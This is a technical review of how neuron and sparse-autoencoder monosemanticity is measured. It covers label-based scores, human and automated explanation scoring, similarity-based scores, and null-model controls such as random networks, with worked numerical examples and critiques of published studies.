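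In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) selected the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept and computed the intersection over union (IoU) of these sets across all concepts. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and 18% in a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 units. Autoencoders with about 65,000 units had less overlap on all five datasets.

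They consider overlap a coarse measure, because a neuron may respond to two concepts at clearly different levels. Their separability score compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations across k concepts:

S = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, the average score was 0.405 for the base model, 0.621 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.680 for the larger one.

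Separability is a questionable measure of monosemanticity. A neuron that takes a different value for each of the 14 classes scores 1, although it responds to all of them. A neuron with high activation for one class and the same low activation for the other 13 scores only 0.31 by the formula, below the base model's average. Fereidouni and colleagues partly fix this by assigning a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to one concept. Autoencoder units meet that condition much more easily than base neurons because they are zero on most inputs, so part of the autoencoders' advantage may come from this rule.

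Erasing concepts is a more practical test. When Fereidouni and colleagues reduced activations according to how typical they were of the target concept, the intervention was more precise in the autoencoders than in the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant neurons to zero, the autoencoders did better in only 19 of 40. Lower overlap therefore did not make it possible to control single concepts reliably through whole units.

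### What an incomplete list of labels does

A unit that detects a concept missing from Broden gets a low score, however selective it is. Bau and colleagues had people judge the labels for units that human raters had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, the judges accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited range of low-level colours and textures.

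Gaps in the feature list can also make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic, and this error is harder to notice. Suppose a neuron responds equally to five unrelated features, and the list contains a random 20% of all features. The list will include at least one of the five 67% of the time. In 61% of those cases it will include exactly one, and the neuron will get an r of 1. A high score against an incomplete list is therefore weak evidence of monosemanticity.

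The list of labelled features sometimes leaves out a whole kind of feature. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that if the labels cover only meanings, a neuron active for both a river bank and a savings bank looks polysemantic, though it may be responding to the word "bank". They measured how much MLP activations overlap between sentences that use the same word with different meanings, and between sentences that express the same meaning with different words. The shared word produced more overlap in all nine language models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Among ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons had a word in common. Their correction, which they call conservative, removed the polysemantic label from about 10% of flagged neurons in GPT-2.

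Even a labelled concept can be missing some of its labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a neuron matches a concept. It either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Checking only the inputs that activate a neuron most, a common practice, fails because it cannot distinguish a neuron for pets from a neuron for animals in general.

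But a measure that is sensitive to missing labels also penalises a neuron for the annotators' omissions. If a neuron fires on every dog and nothing else, but the annotators marked only half of the dogs, its IoU with "dog" is 0.5. A neuron that fires on every dog and on equally many trains also gets 0.5, even with complete labels. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a monosemantic one with incomplete labels.

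Comparing the native basis with random rotations avoids some of these problems, because both are scored on the same list of concepts. Missing labels usually shrink the gap between them, so a clear drop in score under rotation is still good evidence that the listed concepts align better with the neuron axes than with random ones. This evidence doesn't cover unlisted concepts, which may align better or worse.

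## Scoring neurons from the inputs that activate them

A neuron can be selective for something that nobody has thought to label. Researchers can score such a neuron by checking whether the inputs that activate it have something in common. People or a language model can judge this, or a formula can compare the inputs with one another. With all three methods, the score depends heavily on which inputs researchers examine.

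### 660 neurons judged blind

Elhage and colleagues used human judges in their 2022 work on softmax linear units, or SoLU, the activation function mentioned earlier that shrinks activity spread over many neurons. It is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values. SoLU maps (4, 1, 4, 1) to about (2, 0, 2, 0), so it makes activity sparser without a strict limit on the number of active neurons.

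"Softmax Linear Units" compares language models trained with and without SoLU at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. SoLU alone reduced performance as much as making a model 30 to 50% smaller, so the SoLU models add a normalisation step, LayerNorm, after it. The paper also includes a 16-layer control with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, to separate the effects of the two.

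The researchers drew 60 random neurons from each of these 11 models, 660 in all. Some of them then judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets in which it fires strongly, with the firing highlighted, and spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

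In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed without SoLU and about 60% with it. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The LayerNorm-only control scored about halfway between the 16-layer baseline and the 16-layer SoLU model, so the normalisation may account for part of the gain.

With 60 neurons per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The gain of 25 points is convincing because it recurred at four model sizes. The gain of 9 points at 64 layers could easily be chance. The control's result is too imprecise to show how much of the gain comes from SoLU and how much from LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

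The judges also applied different standards. All of them passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons, but one passed only about 20% of the baseline neurons, compared with 40% for the other two. In discussions afterwards, this judge turned out to be less willing to ignore small activations.

### What the strongest activations hide

The main problem with the study turned out to be that the top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active, not when it is weakly active. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons monosemantic at large activations would also be monosemantic in general. In a caveat added after publication, they write that further experiments made them doubt this, especially for networks designed to have monosemantic large activations. They now consider the metric a poor guide for experiments on architecture.

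The two-neuron example shows how badly the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. At 45 degrees, neuron 1 has activation 0.71 when only one feature is present and 1.41 when both are. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 25 contain both features, so the 20 strongest activations almost always come from these. A judge would find that "s₁ together with s₂" fits all 20 and mark the neuron interpretable, even though about 97% of the inputs that activate it contain only one of the features.

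The SoLU models have a further difficulty, the spread-out features that LayerNorm may let through. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of a vector, so it cancels the denominator of the softmax:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

SoLU's exponential still gives more weight to the larger activations within a vector, but its shrinking of whole vectors doesn't affect the next layer. The judges saw the activations before LayerNorm, where features spread across many neurons are small and easy to miss.

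To test this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, not blind, and limited to one neuron, but the effect was large and in the predicted direction. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to read and others harder to find.

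Showing only examples that activate a neuron also hides how many relevant inputs fail to activate it. A neuron that fires on a tenth of all mentions of music would look as good as one that fires on all of them, unless a snippet happened to contain a mention that didn't activate the neuron.

### Sampling the whole range of activation

Looking at weak activations as well fixes the first problem. The same group did this in 2023 when it compared the neurons of a one-layer language model with the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on their activations. It divided the range of each neuron and autoencoder unit, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from every interval. A blinded judge then scored how well the examples from each interval fitted the overall hypothesis about that neuron or unit.

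The judge scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the judge could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of the autoencoder units scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Strong activations fitted the hypotheses better than weak ones. For example, one autoencoder unit responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens that activated it strongly but only 25% of those that barely activated it, so its top 20 examples alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

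Examples can be sampled across the range of activation strengths by quantile or by equal intervals. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automated explanations, divides a unit's activating examples into four quantiles of strength and takes five from each. Quantiles contain equal numbers of examples, so they show what a unit usually does, while equal intervals include more of the rare, strong activations. For the neuron at 45 degrees, half of the examples sampled by equal intervals would contain both features, compared with about one in forty sampled by quantile. Strong activations usually affect the network's output more, which is a reason to use equal intervals. Either method is defensible, but a study should state which one it used.

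### Letting a language model explain and predict

Human judgement is slow, and large models have millions of neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced a procedure that uses language models instead of people to score neurons.

1. Collect the texts that activate a neuron most, and put its activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show some of these texts and activations to a language model, the explainer, and ask what the neuron responds to.
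3. Give the explanation to a second model, the simulator, along with new texts. Some of these activate the neuron strongly, and others are random and mostly leave it silent.
4. Ask the simulator to predict the neuron's activation on every token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Detection and fuzzing are variants that need less compute. In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict whether the neuron is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation.

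The procedure tests whether a short description predicts the neuron's activations, not whether the neuron has a single meaning. A polysemantic neuron will score well if the explainer accurately describes it with a phrase like "Korean text or academic citations".

A wrong explanation can also score highly because of the texts chosen to test it. Suppose the explainer sees only the top inputs for the neuron at 45 degrees and concludes that it responds to the two features together. On five more top inputs and five random ones, predictions from this explanation correlate perfectly with the true activations whenever none of the random inputs activates the neuron, which happens 60% of the time. On random inputs alone, the correlation is 0.31. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* therefore reports separate scores for top texts, random texts and a mix of both.

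Random silent texts also make it too easy for an overly broad explanation to score well. For example, a neuron might fire only on dogs but have the explanation "animals". If 2% of random silent texts mention other animals, the explanation is right on every active text and on 98% of silent ones, for an average of 0.99. If half of the silent texts were about other animals, the average would fall to about 0.75. Detecting overly broad explanations therefore requires silent texts that resemble the active ones.

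### What counts as chance

In theory, a useless explanation should get a correlation of 0 in simulation and an accuracy of 0.5 in detection. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a scorer can infer much of the answer from the test texts alone.

The simulation score pools the tokens of all texts, so it mixes two abilities: knowing which texts activate the neuron, and knowing which tokens within them do. Chen separates these as

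r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' average values. η² is the share of the variance in true activation that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicts the same value for every token in a text has η̂ = 1, which removes the first term. Its score can still be as high as η, even though its predictions don't show which tokens matter.

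For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL in OpenAI's published data, η averages 0.288. GPT-4, which read the explanations, scored 0.160 on the same texts. The data files list the top five texts first, and a rule that uses only this order, predicting activity on the first five texts, scores 0.227. GPT-4's score is lower than that, although it could look respectable compared with 0.

Fuzzing had a different leak. Neuronpedia, a public site that stores explanations of autoencoder units, crops its examples so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token. For 500 units of an autoencoder on GPT-2 small, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the silent examples were placed at random, the rule's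 accuracy would be 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, reached 0.969.

The models may not have used these shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. But a high score is not evidence for an explanation if one can get the same score without the explanation.

Shuffling the explanations between units gives a better chance level. On ordinary text cut at random positions, a commercial model named Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, averaged over 49 units. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both therefore got useful information from the explanations. (Shuffling does not rule out everything, since autoencoders trained on untrained networks can also score well.)

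### Changing the judge, the texts or the draw

A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to explain or that the model explaining and simulating it is weak. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the simulation procedure to images by dividing each image into 16 patches and having a model caption every patch. With the same autoencoder units and images, the average score was 0.20 when a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters did the explaining and simulating, and between 0.33 and 0.35 for most models with 4 billion or more. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score to −0.01. In a small user study with two units, the scores from people and from the language model correlated at 0.62 across 14 images, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

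*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) scored 430 ordinary neurons in image networks with two language models and got nearly identical averages, 0.829 and 0.824. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because both models worked from the same captions and explanations, and the study had already selected neurons whose top 20 images resemble one another. The test also included no images that did not activate the neuron, so an explanation as vague as "an object" could have received a high score.

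*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough test of reliability. It scored about 250 autoencoder units per experiment in two language models, then repeated the scoring with one part of the procedure changed. The table gives the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between units, for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B. A value of 1 would mean every unit keeps its score, and estimates slightly below 0 mean nothing stable remains.

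| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw of active texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

In simulation, the ranking of units changed almost completely when a new sample was drawn from the same text collection. The ten best units from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the variation between text collections may be real, because a unit that responds to computer code would rarely activate on encyclopedia text, but that cannot explain the variation between samples from the same collection.

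Averages over many units were more stable. Across four text collections, the average detection score in Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Comparing the average scores of two networks is therefore safer than picking out their best neurons, provided that both networks are scored with the same procedure. The average simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

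### The Monosemanticity Score

Similarity scores do away with the explanation and measure directly how alike the activating inputs are. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known one, the Monosemanticity Score (MS), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A separate image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector, supplies the similarities. The score of a neuron is

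MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. aₙ is the neuron's activation on image n, rescaled so its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for images n and m. A pair counts only to the extent that both images activate the neuron.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores, which go up to 1.00, only make sense if the divisor is the summed weights Σ aₙaₘ. The example below therefore divides by the summed weights.

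Take two photographs of parrots and two of phones. Neuron P responds mainly to parrots, and neuron Q to one parrot and one phone.

| Image | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parrot 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parrot 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Phone 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Phone 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Encoder A assigns a similarity of 0.8 to two images of the same kind and 0 to a parrot and a phone. For neuron P, the pair of parrots has a weight of 0.8, and the other two pairs have weights of 0.2 and 0.16. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.16 = 0.55. For neuron Q, the only similar pair is the two phones, with a weight of 0.16, so its score is 0.11.

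Encoder B ranks the pairs in the same order but gives them all fairly high similarity scores, with 0.9 for images of the same kind and 0.5 for images of different kinds.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron P | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Neuron Q | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Average similarity of all pairs | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The polysemantic neuron gets the same score with encoder B as the parrot neuron gets with encoder A. A raw score therefore means little without the encoder's average similarity, which is the score we would expect if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the images. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) estimates this chance level by randomly shuffling the encoder's vectors among the images and recomputing the score. If we subtract the chance level from the raw score and divide by 1 minus the chance level, neuron P gets 0.39 with either encoder, and neuron Q gets −0.21.

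Real encoders differ just as much. Pach and colleagues found that the original neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, score 0.0135 on average when the encoder is DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and 0.48 when it is a smaller CLIP model. The neurons of a sparse autoencoder of the same width, trained on the last layer, average 0.16 with DINOv2 and 0.59 with the smaller CLIP model. If the original neurons' average is treated as chance and the scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the autoencoder's averages become 0.15 and 0.21, which are much closer.

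Scores also depend on how the encoder measures similarity. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a unit that had a clear label, women's apparel, but one of the lowest scores out of 50. The products it responded to were far apart in the space used to compare them.

Rescaling the activations causes a less obvious problem. If we add a fifth image on which neuron P has an activation of −1, the weights for the first four images become 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the score with encoder A falls from 0.55 to 0.29, close to the chance level of 0.27. The neuron still prefers parrots, but images that barely affect it now get about half of the maximum weight. The original CLIP neurons can take both signs, and in each layer their scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.0004 around the average of 0.0135. These neurons are unlikely to all be equally hard to interpret. The score probably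 cannot distinguish between them, and part of the autoencoder's advantage probably comes from having exact zeros. A top-k gate would give a network the same advantage over one without a gate.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 top images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority of three answers agreed with MS 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. This is good evidence that people can see large differences in the score. But people saw only the images that activated each neuron most strongly, so the study, like the SoLU experiment, didn't test weaker activations.

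### The Tversky score

To avoid an external encoder, Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, compare images by the autoencoder units they activate. A unit counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average over the training data. If B and B′ are the sets of active units for two images, their similarity is

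T = |B ∩ B′| / (|B ∩ B′| + α|B \ B′| + β|B′ \ B|)

The numerator counts the units that both images activate, and the last two terms of the denominator count the units that only one image activates. The formula comes from Amos Tversky's theory of how people judge similarity. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T the IoU of the two sets, the same measure that Network Dissection uses. A unit's Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average of T over up to 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of images that activate it.

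The idea is that a meaningful feature tends to be active with the same other features. A unit for bird wings will often be active along with units for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic unit will be active with different units on different images.

In the four-image example, suppose the images activate these units.

| Image | Active units |
| --- | --- |
| Parrot 1 | P, Q, beak, feathers |
| Parrot 2 | P, beak, feathers |
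| Phone 1 | Q, screen, buttons |
| Phone 2 | screen, buttons |

Unit P is active on the two parrots, which share three of four units, so it scores 0.75. Unit Q is active on parrot 1 and phone 1, which share only one of six units, Q itself, so Q scores 0.17.

That 0.17 reflects a peculiarity of the score, which always counts the unit itself among the things its images have in common. If k units are active on each image and two images share only the unit under examination, T is 1/(2k − 1). This is 0.008 for k = 64 and 0.05 for k = 10. With k = 1, every unit gets a perfect score, however many unrelated things it responds to. Filus and Pokuciński found that top-k autoencoders with k = 10 scored higher than those with larger k, and this effect may explain part of the difference.

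The companions can also make the score too low. A unit for the colour red may respond to roses, buses and lipstick, which have little else in common, and so get a low score despite having one meaning. In a layer of 512 neurons where each input activates 8 independent features, one per neuron, every neuron would score about 0.07. Splitting one feature into several near-copies, by contrast, raises the score because the copies are active together. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score mainly for natural images, where concepts tend to occur in regular contexts. They suggest also measuring how much the images' vectors vary, to check for misleading companions.

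### How well the scores agree

Filus and Pokuciński compared the two similarity scores on 18 autoencoders for each of three image models. With DINOv3, whose vectors for different images have an average similarity of only 0.07, the scores ranked units similarly, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 autoencoders. With CLIP, where the average similarity is 0.52, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

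They also tested whether high scores go with more effective interventions. For each of 100 image classes, they set to zero the units a linear classifier relied on most and measured how far its accuracy on that class fell. When they zeroed four units, accuracy fell more for autoencoders with higher average scores.

| Image model | Correlation with Tversky score | Correlation with MS |
| --- | --- | --- |
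| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score did better with CLIP, where the encoder's high average similarity hurts MS most. But the 18 autoencoders differed in how many units they allow to be active. Stricter sparsity can by itself raise the Tversky score and can also concentrate a class in fewer units, so the correlations do not show that the score identifies which units within one autoencoder are monosemantic.

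Chiaburu and colleagues compared MS with the automated explanation score across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, and found no clear correlation. They conclude that no single score of this kind can establish whether units are interpretable. However, they computed MS with the printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs. In the four-image example, this gives neuron P a score of 0.11 instead of 0.55, and adding 96 images that don't activate the neuron lowers it to 0.0001. This version mostly measures how often a unit is active, which fits their results. For all nine combinations of image model and dataset, MS was highest for the autoencoder with about half of its units active, lower for the one with 20% and lowest for the one with 0.8%. Recomputing MS by dividing by the summed weights would show whether the two scores disagree.

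## Signals that appear without learned alignment

Even before training, a layer can have heavy-tailed activations, a large privilege gap and neurons that are easy to describe. The gate, the data and the analysis can each produce these signals. To measure how much of a result comes from these sources, researchers use a null model, which is a case without learned alignment put through the same analysis. Random rotations remove the special role of the neuron axes, but a gate gives the axes a special role even without learning, so rotation alone is not a sufficient null model.

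### Heavy tails from noise and a gate

Suppose the neurons of a layer receive independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The layer has no features, so nothing can align with its neurons. Before the gate the kurtosis is 3. A ReLU turns the negative half of the values into zeros, which leaves a mean of 0.399, a variance of 0.341 and a fourth central moment of 0.628. The kurtosis is then

K = 0.628 / 0.341² ≈ 5.4

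If the gate keeps only the top 10% of values (those above 1.28), the variance is 0.294 and the fourth central moment is 0.953, so the kurtosis is about 11. A stricter gate sets more values to zero, which makes the few nonzero values more extreme relative to the rest.

If an untrained ReLU layer's weights are independent Gaussian samples and its biases are zero, its pre-activations for any fixed input are also independent Gaussian samples with equal variance. The layer therefore has an across-neuron kurtosis of about 5.4, even on real text or images.

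The table gives across-neuron values for a layer of 512 neurons. A random rotation brings kurtosis to about 3.0 and Hoyer's index to about 0.21 in every row.

| Activations | Kurtosis | Hoyer's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, no gate | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| Noise after a ReLU | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| Noise, top 10% kept | 11 | 0.72 |
| Noise, top 8 kept | 66 | 0.92 |
| Eight equal activations, whatever they mean | 62 | 0.92 |

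Every gated row has a positive privilege gap, so a gap in gated activations is not by itself evidence of learning. If the eight equal activations are eight cleanly separated features, kurtosis puts the last two rows in the wrong order, with a gap of about 59 for perfect alignment and 63 for noise. After a top-k gate, kurtosis depends mostly on k and the width of the layer, both of which the researchers chose.

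### Inputs and neurons of different sizes

Heavy tails can also come from the sizes of the inputs. Suppose the activations are Gaussian in every direction, but 10% of inputs produce vectors three times as long as the rest. The average variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the average fourth power is 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81) = 27. The kurtosis across inputs is

K = 27 / 1.8² ≈ 8.3

Rotation doesn't change the length of each vector, so the value is 8.3 in every basis and the privilege gap is zero. Here, comparing against rotations does expose the artifact. Across-neuron kurtosis avoids the artifact because multiplying all the values on one input by the same number doesn't change their kurtosis.

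Uneven norms can still exaggerate a real gap. If activations have zero mean and their direction is independent of their length, these norms multiply every across-input kurtosis by 2.78. A kurtosis of 4 in the native basis and 3 in a rotated basis become 11.1 and 8.3, so the gap grows from 1 to 2.8 with no change in alignment. Two networks with different norms are hard to compare on this measure until the norms are equalised.

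The same arithmetic applies if 10% of the neurons, rather than 10% of the inputs, have three times the standard deviation of the others. The across-neuron kurtosis is then about 8.3 in the native basis and 3 after rotation. This gap arises without a gate or a rare feature, which is another reason to rescale the neurons to equal variance before rotating.

### What each null model rules out

Matched noise is the most direct control for a gate.

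1. Record the activations just before the gate and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Draw Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance.
3. Pass the noise through the same gate, with the same threshold or the same k.
4. Compute the measure on the result, in the native basis and after random rotations.

The noise has the same mean and covariance as the real activations but contains no rare features. If it produces the same gap, the gate and the covariance are enough to explain the gap. A larger gap in the real activations is evidence that something else contributes, though not necessarily learning, since random weights can preserve structure that was already in the data. The control can also hide learned alignment, because if training aligned the features partly by changing the covariance, the noise also contains that part of the alignment.

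An untrained copy of the network controls for the data and the architecture, because real inputs pass through random weights and the same gate. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that clusters of activity were easier to interpret than single neurons in a trained image network, but that this difference was already present before training. Training changed the content of the responses. Low-level properties such as colour predicted them best before training, and labels did afterwards.

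The copy should start from the same weights as the trained network, or at least from weights of the same scale. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained small ReLU networks on two tasks, using initial weights of different scales. With small initial weights, up to about 60% of hidden units came to respond in only one task. With large initial weights, the hidden layer changed little from its random start, and most of the learning happened in the output weights. A network can therefore perform well while its hidden neurons keep much of their initial selectivity.

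Even learned selectivity can depend on the random initial weights. In the networks with small initial weights, the units that responded in both tasks were those whose starting weights from the two task cues were positively correlated. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* likewise finds that average selectivity rises with learning, but that the neurons most strongly connected to the output before learning gain the most. A rise in the layer's average selectivity is still good evidence of learning, though which neurons become selective may be partly due to chance.

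Measuring before the gate removes the gate's direct effect. In an untrained layer with independent Gaussian weights, rotating the weights does not change their distribution, so the expected privilege gap before the gate is zero. Bird combined this control with two others, unit-length vectors and a comparison with an untrained network.

This control can miss neurons that become selective only after the gate. Suppose a neuron receives a signal of strength 4 from a feature present on 5% of inputs, plus Gaussian interference with a standard deviation of 1. Its excess kurtosis before the gate is 2.8, compared with 15.05 for the feature alone. If a ReLU then passes only values above 2.5, the feature is present on about 89% of the inputs that activate the neuron. So a neuron can be fairly monosemantic after the gate even if the gap before it is small.

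For scores that use labels, researchers can shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the analysis to see how high a score chance alone would give. Beating that score doesn't show that the network learned the match, since an untrained neuron sensitive to green will detect forests better than chance. It also doesn't show that the neuron responds to the labelled concept rather than to something that accompanies it.

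Dividing every activation vector by its length removes the effect of uneven norms but not the effect of the gate, because ReLU noise scaled to length 1 still has an across-neuron kurtosis of about 5.4. The division can also do harm by amplifying noise, since an input that activates no feature may produce a short noise vector, which becomes as long as any other. In the two-neuron example, 90.25% of the activation vectors are zero and cannot be normalised.

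The analysis needs its own null model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a trained translator that maps a model's internal vectors to its vocabulary, and scored how coherent the resulting word lists were. The translator raised the scores even for randomly generated matrices, so comparing it with an older method without this random baseline would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. A minority of the directions tested in the real model had high scores, but most were no more interpretable than random ones.

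### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The largest body of evidence on null models comes from studies of sparse autoencoders. These are themselves sparsity mechanisms, and researchers score their units much as they score neurons.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so no token had a consistent representation.

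They scored 100 units from each autoencoder by fuzzing, which tests explanations using marked tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random models overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The scores therefore reflect more than chance, but giving each word the same input vector every time seems to be enough to produce a good score. Random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

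Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores missed by measuring how evenly each unit's activation is spread over different tokens. Units in the random models tended to fire on one token or a few, while in the trained model the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. A random network can have many units that fire only on a single word, such as "bank", and these units are easy to explain.

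The random networks may create sparsity as well as pass on the sparsity of language. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues fed either sparse features or Gaussian noise into a random two-layer network, then tested how sparsely an autoencoder could represent the network's input and output. At the input, the sparse features could be represented clearly more sparsely than the noise. At the output, the difference was much smaller, and even the data produced from noise looked fairly sparse. The gate calculation broadly predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't establish that the same mechanism explains the results for whole transformers.

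The scale of the weights also mattered. On several measures, models with re-randomised weights were more similar to the trained model than the untrained model was. Training changes the size of the weights as well as their content, so a null model whose weights are the wrong size can make an effect of scale look like learned structure.

### Autoencoders with random parts

One can also randomise part of the sparsity mechanism instead of the network. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder determines which units are active, and the decoder gives each unit the direction it adds to the reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random start, using a trained model, Gemma-2-2B.

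The table gives results for autoencoders with 73,728 units, of which about 160 are active at a time. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best unit predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing units can alter one fact about a subject without affecting other facts.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
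| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder with matched covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 on automated explanations, and the one kept near its random start scored 0.88. Even with a random encoder, where training could not affect what each unit responds to, roughly 30% of units scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that current tests cannot establish that features are meaningful.

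The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong. The best probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline equals the trained version on everything. Across all models and layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in 30 of 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three training runs per variant. In a later layer of Gemma, every variant had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them.

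The decoder kept near its random start is also a poor null model. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could rotate by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction. By contrast, the best of 73,728 random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature. The constraint prevents an exact match with most features but leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions are the fairer test, and they fall well short on reconstruction and editing.

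In a synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues stored 3,200 known features of very different frequencies in 100 dimensions. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The top-k version recovered 43%. A network can therefore satisfy its sparsity rule and do its task reasonably well even when most of its units don't correspond to the underlying features.

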